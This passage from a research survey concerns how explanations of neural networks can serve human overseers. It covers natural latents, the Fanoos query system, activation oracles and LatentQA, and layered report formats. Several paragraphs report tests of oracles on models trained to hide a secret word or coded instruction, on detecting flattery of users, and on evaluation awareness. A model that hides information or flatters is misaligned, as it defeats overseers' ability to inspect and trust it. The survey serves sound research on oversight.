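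*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result on the related question of when two people's concepts can be translated into each other. A variable is a natural latent of two parts of a system if the parts are independent once we know the variable, and each part alone is enough to determine it. For example, temperature is a natural latent of two distant chunks of gas in equilibrium.

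Suppose two modellers make the same predictions about the two parts but use different inner variables, each of which accounts for everything the parts share. The theorem is that the first modeller can be certain her variable is a function of the second modeller's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The second modeller's variable must carry everything the two parts share, so anything that both parts reveal must be recoverable from it. Conversely, the second modeller can use one of the parts itself as his variable, so the first modeller's guarantee holds only if her variable can be read from either part alone. The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately.

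An explainer who reports a natural latent can therefore expect an overseer with different concepts to be able to understand it, but it may not be what she needs. Suppose one part of a network holds both D and H, the other holds only a copy of D, and neither holds anything else. Then D is the natural latent, and an overseer who needs H still has to guess it after reading the report. For the same reason, a report of the natural latent would omit a fault that a network records in only one place. If one part holds only D and the other only H, the parts share nothing, and the only natural latent is a constant. In other systems, no natural latent exists at all.

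The essay by paulom examines the hypothesis in terms of overseers' goals. Blackwell's theorem implies that overseers who could want anything will almost never all agree on which of two summaries is better. They can agree much more often if they all act on the same world through the same actions. In one of the essay's examples, the state has two independent factors, with four and five possible values. An overseer who knows the first factor can reach the outcome she wants 99% of the time, and one who knows the second can reach it every time. Whatever outcome she wants, the best four-message summary reports the first factor and the best five-message summary reports the second. In another example, all goals favour the same four-message summary, and only the finer details depend on the goal.

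This suggests that an explainer should study what overseers can do as well as what they want. A regulator and a customer may disagree about almost everything, but if both can only accept or reject a network, they may need much the same information. The essay acknowledges that its theorems show only that some abstractions are usually preferred to others, which is a weak form of the hypothesis. It finds no general reason why readers with different capacities should want related summaries.

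Wentworth and Lorell cite some evidence that concepts are shared in practice. Work by Huh and colleagues suggests that different neural networks largely converge on common internal representations, and researchers have found many human concepts in networks. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, offers a more modest explanation. It compares shared abstractions to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. On this view the convergence is real but may break down when the architecture or the training changes. That seems the safer assumption for an overseer, because she would most want to rely on old concepts when faced with a new kind of model. Even perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't show that their shared variables are the ones that matter for her decision.

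The methods make different choices in the two-fact example because they assume different things about the reader.

| Method | Choice in the two-fact example | Main assumption | Evidence from trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over goals | D or H, whichever has more weight | Known odds for each goal and one scale for payoffs | None; a general calculation |
| Worst case | The joint report | A short list of goals that leaves nobody out | None; a general calculation |
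| Comparison by threshold | Not applicable to two facts | Everyone needs the same yes-or-no fact | Not used in Guo and colleagues' audit |
| Decision calibration | No preference | The reader's loss is in the chosen class | Predictions about images, not internals |
| Omniprediction | Up to three scores instead of one bit | The reader's loss is in the chosen class | Theorems only, in the work by Bateni and colleagues |
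| Natural abstraction | D if both parts hold it; nothing if they share nothing | Most goals need widely shared information | Signs of shared concepts, but no test of their value to overseers |

### Goals the overseer has not formed yet

In most of these examples, the overseer knows what she needs but the explainer doesn't. He could ask her. He may also be able to avoid choosing by publishing D and H under separate headings, so that each overseer can read the one she needs and score 1. Publishing both works when the limit is on how much she can read, not on how much he can publish, and when she can tell from the headings which one to read.

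Neither remedy works if the overseer has not yet formed a goal. A regulator may receive a report years before anyone knows which decisions will depend on it. Decision calibration and omniprediction can cover her future loss functions, but only if someone included those functions in the class beforehand.

Averaging is easier to defend when one overseer is unsure of her own future needs than when the readers are different people. A report of D helps some of those readers at the expense of others, whereas a single overseer bears both the gains and the losses herself. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that she will need D, she has good reason to choose the report of D, worth 0.9 on average, over the joint report, worth 0.75.

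The explainer may also be able to put off the choice. If she keeps the weights and the inputs, she can run the network again and extract H when someone asks for it. This isn't possible for a monitor that must decide within seconds whether to halt a run, or for anyone who no longer has the inputs.

The hardest case is a goal that the overseer forms only because of the explanation. The Google DeepMind researchers who noticed a feature for question marks hadn't set out to look for that flaw in their data, and began to care about it only after they saw the feature. The theorems above don't cover this case because they all fix the set of possible goals before the message arrives. An overseer who receives only the value of D may never learn that the network also tracks H. A simple precaution is to add the names, but not the values, of the variables that the explainer found and left out, so that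 she can ask about any that start to matter.

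## Can the overseer find the right level by asking?

An explainer who doesn't know which facts an overseer needs can let the overseer ask for them. The overseer can also choose the level of abstraction by reading an answer and then requesting more or less detail. This works only if some program can give true answers at several levels and the overseer asks the right questions.

### Changing the level on request

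Bayani and Mitsch (2020), in *Fanoos*, describe an early system that makes an explanation more or less abstract when the user requests it. Someone first supplies a list of terms, each defined by a condition on the inputs or outputs. "High", for instance, might mean in the top tenth of sample data. Fanoos then works as follows:

1. The user builds a question from these terms. She can ask when the network does something, what it does in some situation, or in what circumstances a combination of inputs and outputs occurs.
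2. Fanoos divides the possible inputs into boxes, each of which gives a range for every input. For each box, it calculates ranges that contain every output the network could produce.
3. It keeps the boxes that might match the question and splits them into smaller ones, down to a limit.
4. For each remaining box, it looks for terms that hold throughout the box but fail just outside it. From these it picks a small set that covers all the boxes. Where no term fits, it reports the numerical ranges.
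5. The user accepts the answer or asks for a more or less abstract one. Fanoos then changes the box sizes and other settings and searches again.

In one exchange about a network that balances a two-part pole on a moving cart, the first line of the answer was that the cart's position was near normal, which covered about 61% of the matching cases by volume. After a request for less abstraction, the first line combined five conditions on the pole's angles and on how fast the pole and cart were moving, and covered about 12%.

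An answer from Fanoos may include situations that don't match the question, but it includes every one that does, unless the user asks only what usually happens. This guarantee is feasible because the systems it was tested on are small. The pole controller is a feed-forward network with seven inputs and two outputs, and the other system is a polynomial that predicts a computer's processor use from five measurements. Halving the range of every input once gives 128 boxes for seven inputs, but more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Fanoos avoids splitting boxes where it can, but that is unlikely to be enough for a language model.

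Fanoos also changes only how finely it describes behaviour. It uses the weights to calculate the boxes, but its terms refer to inputs and outputs, so a user can't ask about a variable inside the network.

Bayani and Mitsch tested the system with more than 130 simulated interactions. On the processor model, a request for less abstraction typically added seven alternatives to the answer, and a request for more abstraction removed seven or eight. The requests changed the text as intended, but no people took part, so the test doesn't show whether the dialogue helps anyone understand a network.

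### Asking a language model about activations

In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, in which a language model receives another model's activations and a question about them in ordinary language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that each training example contains activations, a question and the right answer. For example, researchers instruct the model under study to adopt a personality, record its activations, and train the answering model to describe the studied model's tone. The review questions how well this skill carries over to other kinds of questions.

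Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used a broader mixture of about a million examples. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Besides questions like those above, it learns to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true, and to predict up to 20 tokens that come before or after the ones whose activations it receives. The activations enter at placeholder positions in the question. If *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and *v* is the one from the other model, the oracle continues with

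$$h'=h+\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The added vector has the direction of *v* and the length of *h*, so activations of different sizes have a similar influence.

The researchers tested oracles on models trained to hide a secret. When the secret was a word, an oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. An overseer who asked for the word would still get a wrong answer about four times in five. When the secret was a coded instruction, the figures were 59% for an oracle and 52% for the best such earlier method.

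Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't teach oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often guess. An overseer also can't get to the underlying mechanisms by asking an oracle for more detail. She gets another answer of the same kind, not a set of variables she could intervene on to check the previous one.

The form of a question can affect the answer too. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to some yes-or-no questions whatever the activations contain. Asked whether a model was flattering its user, the oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a random case of flattery above a random case without it 83% of the time, so an overseer reading only the answer would miss useful information in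 the scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) guards against a similar bias by asking whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asking again with the options reversed, and averaging the scores.

Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. The largest gain came from new questions about how a model's reasoning would continue, written to be hard to answer from the text so far. Together, their changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where guessing scores 0. The new oracles' answers were less vague but still often included made-up claims.

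An easy safeguard is to ask the same question several times. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 47% of the time. When they accepted an answer only if at least eight out of ten attempts agreed, 94% of the accepted answers were right. But the oracle met that threshold for only 19% of the items, so an overseer who insists on this level of reliability will usually get no answer.

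### Did the answer come from the activations?

A plausible answer can come from the activations, the text the examined model read, or the answering model's prior knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) introduces ways to separate these sources.

The simplest check is to withhold the activations. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a LatentQA model based on Llama 3.1 was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text and the question. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as accurate on most of the tasks. Success on such questions therefore doesn't show that a method reveals anything beyond the text, which the overseer usually has already.

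A stricter test uses facts that only the examined model was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a model on facts about invented people with invented countries and favourite foods, then asked LatentQA models about them, and every answer was wrong. When they trained the answering model on such facts instead, it reached 45% accuracy on one type of fact, even though the activations came from a model that had never learned them. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since each type of fact had at most ten possible values, but the result shows how an answering model could mislead an overseer by reporting its own knowledge as the examined model's.

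Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with real foods and countries assigned at random to invented people. Oracles for open models got about 14% right, compared with 5% for untrained ones, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. So oracles can extract some information that isn't in the text, but not reliably. They might also work for most concepts and fail for a few. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) investigates such failures by training oracles that differ only in which model supplied their training activations.

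In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to turn an activation into text before anyone asks a question, and another to answer questions using only that text. The overseer can read the text and check whether it supports the answer. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.59 for the gist of a passage and 0.62 for details, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for an activation oracle.

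The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the same model graded the test and supplied the training rewards. About 28% of the texts were mostly repeated phrases. More importantly, the questions were about the original passage, so the scores measure how much of the input can be recovered rather than what the network does with it.

### Which details satisfy people?

A dialogue of this kind ends when the overseer is satisfied, so it matters what satisfies people. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a logic-based program that draws conclusions such as "this ship was fishing illegally". The program isn't a neural network, but it records every step of its reasoning, which makes it easy to vary the detail in an explanation. Their system simplifies an explanation by removing up to three kinds of information: restatements of known facts, rules that connect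 facts to conclusions, and background knowledge.

The researchers analysed ratings from 111 members of the public, who compared simpler and more complex explanations of the same conclusion. The more complex one usually scored higher, but putting back restatements that had been left out didn't raise the ratings. About 65% of those who saw both versions said the longer one added nothing. Participants also saw no need for a note that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25.

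Most participants valued the connecting rules, which showed how the facts in the explanation fitted together. Opinions on background knowledge varied with the scenario and the reader. Five people with a defence background gave broadly similar ratings and comments, though that is too few for firm conclusions.

If the same is true of explanations of networks, "more detail" and "less detail" are crude requests. An overseer of the thirteen-variable network might want the rule that the answer is True when the two comparisons agree, but not the coefficient 0.99. A dialogue that let her ask for the rules and the numbers separately would serve her better.

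Blom and colleagues point out that they measured preferences, not whether the explanations help people decide. An earlier experiment on AI-assisted decisions showed that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. An overseer who stops asking once she feels satisfied may therefore stop too soon.

### Setting a level before the first question

Even a dialogue needs a starting level. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, propose a three-step way to set one:

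1. Establish who will receive the explanation, how much expertise and time they have, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether the system needs explanations to operate, for example to get a safety certificate.
2. Find out which kinds of explanation are technically possible.
3. Choose the form and detail of the explanation so that its total benefit to society exceeds its cost.

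They list seven drawbacks of providing explanations: the work of designing them, lower accuracy, the need to store records of decisions, exposure of trade secrets, helping people game the system, precedents that limit later decisions, and product delays. A music recommender does little harm, so explaining it has little benefit. Explaining the image recognition in a self-driving car could help find the cause of a crash, which justifies accepting much greater drawbacks.

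The proposal identifies the right considerations but gives no way to measure them. A decision problem lets us calculate part of an explanation's benefit. In the deployment example, the 90% reliable explanation is worth 5.1 to an overseer who would lose 40 from a faulty network, and nothing to one who would lose only 2. Harms to other people, such as exposed trade secrets, need a separate estimate.

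### Questions the overseer doesn't think to ask

We can learn something from the overseer's questions, but only about the goals and dangers she already has in mind. In AuditBench, agents sometimes kept asking general questions even when they had sparse features that pointed to the fault.

An ideal reasoner spends resources on a question only if the answer might change her decision. Suppose the overseer in the deployment example has never considered that a network could compare the wrong pairs, and feels certain that this one is sound. She expects only one answer to the question of which pairs it compares, so she calculates that the question is worth nothing and deploys the network without asking. If the real chance of a fault is 30%, her average payoff is −5. It would have been 7 if she had learned the truth and understood it, so the question was actually worth 12.

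**Unprompted warnings** could tell the overseer about the fault before she asks. Beaudouin and colleagues include known weaknesses and restrictions on use among the things an explanation can report. If a warning system is right 90% of the time about both sound and faulty networks, and she follows it, her average rises from −5 to 5.1. The warning has to state the consequence, not just which pairs the network compares.

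False alarms limit how many dangers a warning system can cover. If it runs 100 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound network will trigger at least one warning more than 99% of the time. Keeping that figure below 10% requires a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.1% per check. Someone also has to choose the checks. A text written before the overseer asks anything, like the one Zhao and colleagues produce, might mention a danger that no check covers, but the overseer would have to notice it among everything else in the text.

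**A fixed minimum report** answers a set list of questions whether or not the overseer asks them. Some laws already work this way. Beaudouin and colleagues cite a French law that requires the government to disclose how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, what data it used and their source, its parameters and their weights, and the operations it carried out. American banks must give the main reasons for refusing a loan. A fixed list gives an overseer the benefit of other people's thinking about possible dangers, and makes it harder for a developer to leave out an awkward answer.

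The list also has to specify the level of abstraction of the answers. A request for a large neural network's parameters and weights, taken literally, could produce billions of numbers that nobody can use. A question such as "on which kinds of input has nobody tested this description?" would help the overseer in the deployment example much more. Even a well-written list covers only the dangers its drafters knew about, and a long one makes her spend time reading items that don't matter to her.

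**A nested report** starts with an overview, and the overseer can open any part of it for more detail. Beaudouin and colleagues mention such layered explanations, and Blom and colleagues' system produces them. This format can save her a lot of reading time. If a report has 1,000 items under ten headings, with ten subheadings per heading and ten items per subheading, she can reach any item by reading 30 lines.

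This works only if the headings reliably indicate the details beneath them. A broad feature that fails to activate on some of its cases would make a misleading heading, although nested dictionaries reduce that risk. The best short summary may also be a poor outline for the best long one, as the twelve-fault example showed. An overseer also has no particular reason to open the part that describes a danger they haven't imagined.

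| Remedy | A danger the overseer hasn't imagined | A danger nobody has imagined | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted warnings | She learns of it if a check covers it | She may learn of it if a check looks for anything unusual | False alarms |
| Fixed minimum report | She learns of it if a question on the list covers it | Probably missed | Time spent on irrelevant items |
| Nested report | She learns of it only if she opens the right part | The same, provided the method recorded it at all | Headings that mislead |

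A nested report can combine the remedies by putting the warnings and the minimum answers on its first page, where the overseer will see them before choosing what to open. Neither Beaudouin and colleagues nor Blom and colleagues tested whether any of this improves decisions. An auditing game could test it. Every auditor would get the same tool for asking questions, only some would also get the first page, and the hidden faults would be of a kind that no auditor had reason to suspect.
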